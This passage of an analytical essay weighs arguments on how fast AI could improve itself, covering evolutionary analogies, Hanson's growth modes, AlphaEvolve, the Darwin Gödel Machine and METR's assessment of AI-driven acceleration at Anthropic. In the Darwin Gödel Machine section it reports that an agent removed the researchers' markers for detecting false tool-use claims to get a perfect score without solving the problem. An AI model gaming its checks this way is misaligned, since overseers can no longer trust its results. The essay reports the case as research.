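Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, as hominids used their brains for more things and competed more on intelligence. Some of the growth that looks like a good return could therefore come from stronger selection.

The growth model shows how much this matters. Suppose ability rose fourfold at a steady rate, while selection on intelligence did one of the following:

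| Selection on intelligence | Implied *d* | Growth of a mind that improves itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed constant | 0 | Exponential |
| Rose fourfold, in step with ability | 1 | Steady |
| Rose sixteenfold, as the square of ability | 2 | Slows down |

A fourfold rise in selection is enough to remove the explosion, and nobody can measure selection over millions of years accurately enough to rule out such a rise.

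Yudkowsky replies that the returns on each mutation can't have fallen very far. Mutations with tiny advantages rarely spread, so if the benefits had kept shrinking, evolution would nearly have stopped. He makes the same argument even about a 2007 claim by John Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since farming began.

This reply sets a minimum for how much a mutation helped its carriers reproduce, but not for how much cleverer it made them. Yudkowsky accepts that these can differ. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer than the rest, a tiny difference in ability brings a large reproductive advantage. Competition for status or allies could have a similar effect. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such outsized reward for being slightly better than its rivals, so the hominid record may overstate its returns from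 greater intelligence.

He also argues that if the returns had fallen steeply, the leading species should have slowed down and others should have caught up. This seems to have happened with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead. Instead, only one species has language and technology. But *Homo sapiens* had close rivals until Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and our ancestors may have helped to drive them out. Our present lead is therefore not good evidence that one species was always far ahead.

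### Gains that can happen only once

People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, which suggests that a modestly better brain makes a species far more capable. But the landing was the work of many people, in a population of billions who share what they learn through language. If most of our advantage came from becoming able to share knowledge, an AI that already learns from human writing can't make the same gain again. Pope's argument about culture leads to a similar conclusion.

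Yudkowsky answers that people may have only just begun to share knowledge well. AIs might transfer whole skills directly instead of relying on speech and writing, and developers could run thousands of copies of the best AI. He suggests we might be closer to 1% than 99% of the way past the threshold.

He also gives the obvious answer to this, which is that the first 1% may bring most of the benefit. Suppose what matters is how much learning one individual can draw on, counting their own and whatever part of everyone else's gets shared:

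| Group | Lifetimes of learning available to each member |
| --- | --- |
| 100 million who share nothing | 1 |
| 1,000 who share 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 who share everything | 1,000 |
| 100 million who share 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million who share everything | 100 million |

A thousand individuals who share a little of what they learn do better than 100 million who share nothing, but even perfect sharing would leave a thousand individuals far behind 100 million people who share 1%. Better sharing still helps a great deal when the populations are the same size. In the example, 100 million AIs that shared everything would each have 100 times as much to draw on as the 100 million people, though much of what they learned would probably overlap.

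Yudkowsky also asks why, if sharing knowledge brought a single gain long ago, printing and the Industrial Revolution seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. This is not very convincing, because the Industrial Revolution came three centuries after printing and had many other causes.

Another supposed threshold is the ability to think about anything, which people have already crossed if Deutsch is right that they are universal explainers. Yudkowsky doubts that we have crossed any such threshold, because many people try to understand linear algebra and fail. Such a person could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, given endless time and paper, and would still not understand linear algebra.

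In a sense, every gain can be made only once, like the invention of the steam engine, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for new gains to run out at the human level. That seems right, but the next gain need not be as large as the last. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to how large the next gain will be, because much of that gap comes from culture, which AI models already learn from.

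### What evolution was selecting for

The jump from chimpanzees to humans may also look sudden because evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that now interest us. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Selection favoured chimpanzees that had more surviving offspring, and being slightly better at science or technology did little to increase that number. Passing on knowledge helps a whole group but barely helps the individual who does it. Some fairly simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at building a culture, even though selection didn't favour those changes. Once such abilities did help individuals have more surviving offspring, they could improve quickly.

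Because AI developers constantly select for usefulness, Christiano expects it to rise more smoothly, with slightly weaker AI changing the world before very powerful AI arrives. He calls this a slow takeoff, but growth would still be fast. He expects world output to double within some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

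Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) questions both halves of the argument. Culture may not be much use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. If each copy of a skill has a 90% chance of being accurate, a chain of copies lasts ten steps on average, and at 95% it lasts 20. A small improvement in memory or social skill might therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, whatever evolution was selecting for. Developers can also miss simple ideas for years. Ngo's example is neural networks, which mainstream AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. If computers keep getting faster in the meantime, the idea may produce a bigger jump when someone tries it.

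Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. These estimates are hard to use because commenters on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* disagreed about which side the first claim would support if it were true.

Rohin Shah replied there that what evolution or developers select for matters, not how clever they are. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because they already know so much mathematics. Their progress looks sudden only because they weren't trying to learn algebra before. Shah thought even developers as blind as evolution would make fairly smooth progress if they kept choosing the most useful systems. Ngo was less sure. He imagined people breeding monkeys for progress towards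 a technological civilisation, and leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the human one.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky agreed that progress in general ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it. But he thought human evolution still shows something about which designs are possible. Adding fairly few genes turned an ape that could do only ape things into an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants. He roughly estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but less than 10% of our effect on the world. He concluded that there must be small changes that open up many fields at once, and that AI researchers might find one.

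He is right that such changes can exist, but Christiano's explanation makes the human case weaker evidence that AI will make most of its progress through them. Language models have also become useful for many kinds of work while still lacking some human abilities. No ape could ever do a tenth of a chemist's job, so in this respect AI has followed Christiano's picture more closely than it has followed the evolution of humans from apes.

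### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, based his forecast on curves fitted to estimates of world output going back two million years, so it requires no theory of how minds improve. According to Open Philanthropy, he was the first to study output over such a long period, whereas earlier researchers had used population.

In his May 2000 revision, Hanson preferred a curve that combines three exponential growth modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. In each mode, output doubles in a roughly constant time, and each new mode is much faster than the last. The curve had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best continuously accelerating curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

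For comparison he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. Dividing each doubling time by the next gives the speed-up between modes. If the next speed-up matches one of these, dividing industry's 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by it gives the next doubling time:

| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if this speed-up recurs |
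| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | 34 million | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 | about 152 times | about 2.2 weeks |
| Farming | 909 | about 246 times | about 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 | about 144 times | about 2.3 weeks |

With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow nearly seven million-fold in a year. Hanson admitted that it is hard to see how this could happen, but pointed out that earlier jumps would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. Someone who knew only the first three doubling times could have predicted that the next growth mode would double output every four to six years. At its fastest so far, output has doubled about every 15 years, so the prediction would have been roughly three times too fast. That is quite good for a change this large, although Hanson fitted the curve behind these doubling times with hindsight.

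The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponentials. This gave industry a doubling time of 15 years and added a mode between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. With this curve, the same method gives a next doubling time between about 18 days and four years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early message about the work, gave a range of one month to four years. The abstract of a later version said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

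He was less confident about when the next mode would begin. If industry multiplied output as much as hunting or farming had, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had already passed. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

Hanson also checked what his curves would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century. The four-exponential curve predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred curve predicted only 22-fold. That curve has since predicted too much growth. It puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020, when the growth rate should have been halfway between the two modes' rates, doubling output every 12.5 years. Since 2000, world output has grown by roughly 3 to 4% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 20 years.

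### Three jumps and very little data

The economist Brad De Long estimated world output for most of this period from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 220,000 years, which is almost exactly his doubling time for hunting. If the first estimate had been 100,000 people, the doubling time would be 540,000 years.

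The early farming figures are not much better. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces the economist Michael Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel was criticising the idea that growth has always been accelerating, but De Long's series, and therefore Hanson's, uses the same population estimates.

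In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor" and tests his model against archaeology instead. The model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, whereas many researchers have proposed a sudden revolution in behaviour about 50,000 years ago. He thinks recent findings favour a gradual change. But a gradual change would fit continuous acceleration just as well, so the findings do little to show that history consists of separate growth modes.

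Three speed-ups would be very few to extrapolate from even if the data were perfect. If they vary randomly around a typical value, with a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95% prediction range for the next doubling time runs from about three days to eight weeks, much wider than the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the table. One of the three speed-ups also compares animal brains with human output, which Hanson says are not directly comparable. With only the other two, the range runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years, which would be slower than the industrial mode in his model.

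Economic growth may not have come in a series of modes. Garfinkel thinks the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution could have been a single event, and that this fits the evidence at least as well as a long accelerating trend does. *A note on historical economic growth* says modern growth could come from either continuous acceleration or a new mode, and that a new mode would raise the question of whether another could follow. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that if growth comes in modes, we might expect slower growth than an accelerating trend would give, until a new and perhaps much faster mode arrives.

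Yudkowsky's main objection is that people who reason from past patterns choose different patterns. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, while Ray Kurzweil compared it with the progress of computer chips. Someone online put it in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky also thought we know far too little for anyone to say that the next doubling time will be between a month and a year. The prediction ranges support this view. Still, Hanson's work gives some reason to doubt that growth must stay near its present rate, since that rate has risen a great deal before.

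### One project or the whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI could improve itself. Both thought growth could become much faster. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, while Yudkowsky expected one AI project to pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and emerge only when it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this might work. Sets of tools often help to improve one another, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. He counted no more than three in history that greatly changed world growth.

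Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, years before most people had heard of them. The team used better tools to make better tools, yet never became so productive that others couldn't keep up. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

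Hanson also listed conditions that make the winner of a competition more or less dominant. A lead shrinks when competitors can copy one another, use common standards or depend on one another for supplies. It grows when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread to many groups. He attributed this change mainly to information leaking more easily, which he expected to continue.

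Yudkowsky largely accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output helps it produce more. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. The team's software helped them write more software, but it didn't improve their brains.

In his 2013 paper he compared countries with species. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import hominid genes, so they fell further behind. An AI's improvements might be equally hard to transfer if its design was very different from its rivals' or its developers kept their work secret. But if AIs have similar designs, their owners may earn more by selling an improvement to everyone than by keeping it to themselves.

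The speed of growth also affects how much a lead is worth. Suppose two projects grow at the same rate, but one is seven days ahead. If they double every 15 years, like the industrial economy, the leader is less than 0.1% ahead. If they double every two weeks, it is about 41% ahead, and if they double every day, it is 128 times as far along. Hanson's own growth forecast would therefore make a short lead much more valuable than it is today. But if the second project can copy each advance within a day, it is at most one day behind, and even with daily doubling the leader is at most twice as far along. The disagreement depends heavily on whether copying speeds up as much as growth does.

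Yudkowsky kept expecting a single leader, mainly because he expected very high returns from self-improvement. He became more open to Hanson's view after seeing open-source chess programs improve faster by sharing ideas. Hanson had imagined that the first human-level AIs would be computer copies of scanned brains, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. Hanson's argument about leaks doesn't depend on brain scans, though. Several AI companies have so far stayed fairly close together, partly because researchers change jobs and publish their methods. This supports Hanson's view while people still do much of the work of improving AI, but it is weaker evidence about AI that mostly improves itself.

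## Where present AI systems fall

Several AI systems already improve parts of themselves, or parts of the process that makes them. Whether one is weakly or strongly self-improving depends on whether the changes improve the part of the system that comes up with them.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs in which a language model provides the variation and an automatic test provides the selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the steps:

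1. A person writes a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that runs a program and scores it.
2. The system picks a parent from its database of programs and shows it to the language model, along with other good programs and their results.
3. The model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The evaluation function scores the edited program, which goes into the database, and the system returns to step 2.

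Unlike natural mutations, which are blind, these edits come from a model that has learned from a great deal of human programming, is given the scores of earlier attempts, and can change several connected parts of a program at once. An earlier Google DeepMind system, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions from a small model and gained nothing from a bigger one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it gets better at improving programs as language models improve.

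AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49, and for 56 years nobody found a method of the same kind that needed fewer for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 by improving a standard search program until that program could find better ways to multiply matrices. One of these improved programs took 15 mutations. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%.

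So AlphaEvolve can improve an improver, but this isn't strong self-improvement, because a better program for finding matrix methods doesn't help the language model suggest better edits. During a run, the model, the evaluation function and the rules for choosing parents all stay the same. However, the language model can also suggest instructions for its own prompts, which the system evolves in a separate database, so a little of what the system learns does reach the part that makes the changes.

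People contribute more than just the starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search can be very fast once someone has written a good test, but writing that test may be most of the work.

Other groups have built similar systems, which supports Hanson's view that good ideas leak. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

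### Faster training for its own model

AlphaEvolve can also improve Gemini, the language model that proposes its edits, but only between runs. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip, used to train its Gemini models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) of Google Cloud report that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Google DeepMind (2025) says that such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days.

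The two percentages imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved at most about 5%. Training compute for the largest models has recently grown by about 1% every three days. AlphaEvolve's saving was worth a lot of money, but it brought the next model forward by only a few days.

Suppose Google used the saving to train a slightly better model, and that model was 1% better at finding savings. The next round would save 1.01% instead of 1%. That corresponds to a *k* of about 0.01 in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, which needs a *k* of at least 1 to sustain itself. The actual return could be higher, since a better model might find a kind of saving that the old one couldn't. But there is no sign in the published figures that the loop is close to sustaining itself. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that a round of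 this feedback takes months.

AlphaEvolve's results can also feed back into the model in other ways. It found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which freed up 0.7% of their computing power. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind also says that developers can train new language models on what AlphaEvolve has found. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report a year after the launch, says the team regularly uses the system to design the next generation of Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. Improved chips could help much more than a faster kernel, but each round of improvement takes much longer because designing and manufacturing a chip takes years.

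Many of the most impressive savings don't improve the AI that produced them. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels that run 1.2 to 17 times as fast as a standard baseline, and cuts weeks of development to hours. Much of this work speeds up the systems that choose which ads people see, which doesn't improve the language model that wrote the kernels.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

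AlphaEvolve doesn't normally edit its own code, but the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine in 2003 as a theoretical program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

The system works on coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of later versions. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, and that agent examines some of its own failures and rewrites part of its code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

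The idea is that rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Two comparison runs tested where the gains came from. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could be better programmers but couldn't use that skill to improve the next version. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version. Both ended with lower scores than the full system. The first comparison is especially useful for separating weak from strong self-improvement, because it differed from the full system in whether the improved agents made the changes.

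The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore strongly self-improving to some extent. But it made changes such as adding better tools for viewing and editing files, and trying several solutions before choosing one. The language model, which supplied nearly all of the programming ability, never changed. The agents were roughly like people who get better notebooks and instruments but keep the same brains.

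Suppose the agent's language model could solve 60% of the tasks with perfect tools, and the agent starts at 20%. If each set of changes to its tools closes half the remaining gap, the score rises to 40%, 50%, 55% and so on, but never passes 60%. Getting better at rewriting tools would bring the agent to that limit sooner without raising it. A better language model can raise the limit at once, and newer models have since scored far above 50% with only simple tools.

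Human brains also stayed fixed while culture advanced very far, but large populations had thousands of years to add knowledge that no individual started with. An agent in an 80-round experiment has much less opportunity to do this. It might discover more if it ran longer and worked on problems whose answers nobody knows, so the limit in the example may be too strict for an agent that can store what it learns.

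The system also can't change the tests or the rules for choosing parents, which its designers left for future work. Keeping the tests fixed is partly a safety measure, because an agent that could rewrite them could get a perfect score without improving. In one case, an agent that was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used a tool removed the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem.

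### What later systems can change

Several later systems leave less of the improver fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by judging each agent on how well its descendants do, because an agent that scores well at programming may still produce poor descendants. Similarly, in the experiment by Barnett and colleagues, selection on whole lineages of bacteria favoured an ability to evolve. Another system in the survey, Live-SWE-Agent, writes new tools for itself while working on a task instead of between tasks.

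In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the overall procedure by which agents propose changes to themselves. Hyperagents can rewrite that procedure too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that this makes such systems "fully open-ended" and that the gains carried over to other kinds of task. "Fully" seems too strong while the language model stays the same, but Hyperagents can change a part that was previously fixed.

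*Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, so feedback from the search changes the model's own parameters. Such searches tend to stall when the model can learn only from what is in its prompt, a problem the paper's subtitle calls "in-context evolutionary stagnation". In one set of tests the model writes faster kernels, but practising this won't necessarily make it better at designing training methods.

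| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve, within a run | Programs for a task and some of its own prompts | Language model, tests, rules for choosing parents |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and ways of working | Language model, tests, rules for choosing parents |
| Hyperagents | Also the procedure for making changes | Language model, tests |
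| Search combined with reinforcement learning | Also the model's parameters | Tests, training method |
| A whole AI company | Also the training method and the design of the next model | The researchers' brains |

Feeding results into the next model makes an AI system better at improving itself only if developers then use that model to look for further improvements, and only if it is better at finding them. Suppose a company trains a model on ten thousand successful edits that an earlier one made. The system has become better at improving itself if the new model then suggests better edits, but not if the company uses it only to answer customers' questions or if it has just learned to repeat the earlier edits. How the model is used is mainly up to the company. It is much harder to check from outside whether the model has become better at finding improvements, because public benchmarks rarely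 measure how good a model is at improving models.

### The company as the system

Unlike any of these systems, a whole company includes everything that goes into a new AI model. Its improver consists of the researchers and engineers, the AI models they use and the computers that run their experiments. Each new model becomes part of this improver, so the company is strongly self-improving at least in structure, though this leaves open how much of the improving the models do.

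Yudkowsky's 2002 paper provides a scale for this. Its four stages describe how an AI and its programmers share the work of improving the AI:

1. The AI is no more help to its programmers than an ordinary optimizing compiler.
2. It can improve a handful of its own components, but this is too little to speed up the work noticeably.
3. It may have taken over a large part of the work, but progress depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
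4. It makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time for it.

In the next two stages, the AI first equals the programmers' contribution and then exceeds it. He left these stages off his list because he thought AI researchers considered the subject taboo.

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving belongs in the second stage and fits a prediction in the paper well. Yudkowsky expected an AI that had just become able to help with its own creation to work on small parts of itself, using simple scores that its programmers supplied. He didn't expect evolution to play much of a role, and asked why anyone who had an AI would use "unintelligent design-and-test". AlphaEvolve combines the two by using an AI to make the mutations.

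Present AI systems fit the description less well in how they understand themselves. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could trace its own intelligence to particular pieces of source code. A language model's abilities are encoded in billions of parameters that neither it nor its developers can read like a program. The model can rewrite the code that trains its successor, but it has little more insight into its own workings than we have into our neurons.

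The most public evidence is about Anthropic, which had clearly passed the second stage by mid-2026. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude models write over 90% of the company's code, and that human review is now the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. A company could hand nearly all of its coding to AI and still depend on people to decide what to try.

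One large advance seems to have come from people. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was a bigger advance than earlier models had led people to expect. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved had told the company in interviews that they made these gains without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to support in public. If the attribution is right, a sudden jump in a model's abilities doesn't show that AI caused it.

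### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on what changed afterwards is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses the risks they pose. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined whether Anthropic was making progress faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI.

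Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the material it saw. The material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, counts of code changes, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

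METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered the other evidence and estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

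Including the unreleased models noticeably changed the estimate. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three new models whose training finished between July and October. People outside the company could not have seen this part of the acceleration. Three training runs finished in about four months, which also shows how short a round of improvement has become.

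A benchmark index rising faster isn't enough to show strong self-improvement, because a new method can speed up progress even if AI had no part in inventing it. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it studied, apparently because developers had started making reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR therefore had to consider causes other than AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, but thought that others had probably played a large part in late 2025.

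By October 2026, METR thought that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, about 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), with a lot of uncertainty. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. Progress was therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The same calculation gives 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 times at the high end.

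Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. If AI sped up some of the work 12-fold and didn't help with the rest, that work would have to account for only about 45% of what sets the pace for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

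Redwood Research's earlier *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a best guess that if AI made staff work four times as fast, progress would be only 1.75 times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. That is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's estimates, so the true gain in staff speed may be nearer to four times than to 12.

There are good reasons to distrust such polls. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed. In May 2026, METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In a METR survey from the same month, the median respondent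 reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times.

### What METR could not publish

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the roughly 100-page report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on missing material. Its researchers had all the data and still disagreed about how to interpret it, so readers have to trust a judgement that was difficult to make.

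Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

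METR doesn't take payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to want this result. Its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. But a company selling shares may not mind people thinking its technology is improving quickly.

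The measurement could also overstate or understate the acceleration. The benchmark index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved especially quickly at those. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, part of the apparent doubling is a return to normal. But METR might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are.

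Even so, METR's report is the best evidence so far that better models are helping an AI company produce the next ones noticeably faster. Anthropic in October 2026 seems to fit Yudkowsky's third stage. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few contributions entirely on its own. McCandlish said AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. METR saw some signs that AI's independent contributions would soon play a larger part, which would move the company towards the fourth stage.

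### More code and better research

A large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its research has become. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and takes half of everyone's time, output can at most double, even if coding becomes instant. An AI company may escape part of this limit, because its models can also help plan experiments and analyse results. METR's figure is also a closer measure of final output than a count of code changes, since it measures the models the company produces.

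How well AI does the rest of the research therefore matters, and deciding what to try may be the hardest part to hand over. AlphaEvolve uses an automatic test to choose which programs to keep, so it doesn't depend on its language model to judge which ideas are good. There is no such test for research directions, so an AI choosing one would have to recognise the better ideas itself.

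## What could limit engineered self-improvement

Even if AI took over all the research at an AI company, progress could slow down. Good ideas might become too hard to find, or the AI researchers might run short of compute to test them. Training models, building chip factories and running real-world trials all take time. Some problems have also been proven to require a minimum amount of computation, however capable the AI becomes.

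Recent debate has focused on software because it can improve without new factories. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether progress would keep speeding up if AI systems could do all the research on architectures, training methods and other AI software, but the number of chips stayed fixed.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

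Their simplest example has one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the three doublings require only 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of such doublings would take eight months in total.

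Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because each doubling takes only 50% more work than the last, while the number of researchers doubles.

Forecasters express this with a returns parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Since there are twice as many researchers to do it, it takes

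2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Above 1 progress accelerates, and below 1 it fades. The paper-writing example has an *r* of about 0.63 in the fading case and 1.7 in the accelerating one. In the growth model used earlier, the difficulty curve *d* equals 1/*r* − 1.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts a month. With an *r* of 0.7, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. With an *r* of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and doublings keep getting shorter until physical limits or something else lowers *r*.

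### Estimates of the returns parameter

Estimating *r* requires measuring how fast software improved and how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* developed methods for doing this, and Eth and Davidson report Epoch's central estimates for five fields. The last two columns below apply the formula to these estimates, again assuming that the first doubling takes a month.

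| Field | *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | Six doublings in the first year, then slower |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter | Infinite after 16 months |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% shorter | Infinite after 4.4 months |
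| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 39% shorter | Infinite after 2.6 months |

No real program will become infinitely efficient, but the table shows that small differences in *r* greatly change the outcome. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the 90% range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, progress gradually slows, while at 2.4 it runs away in three months.

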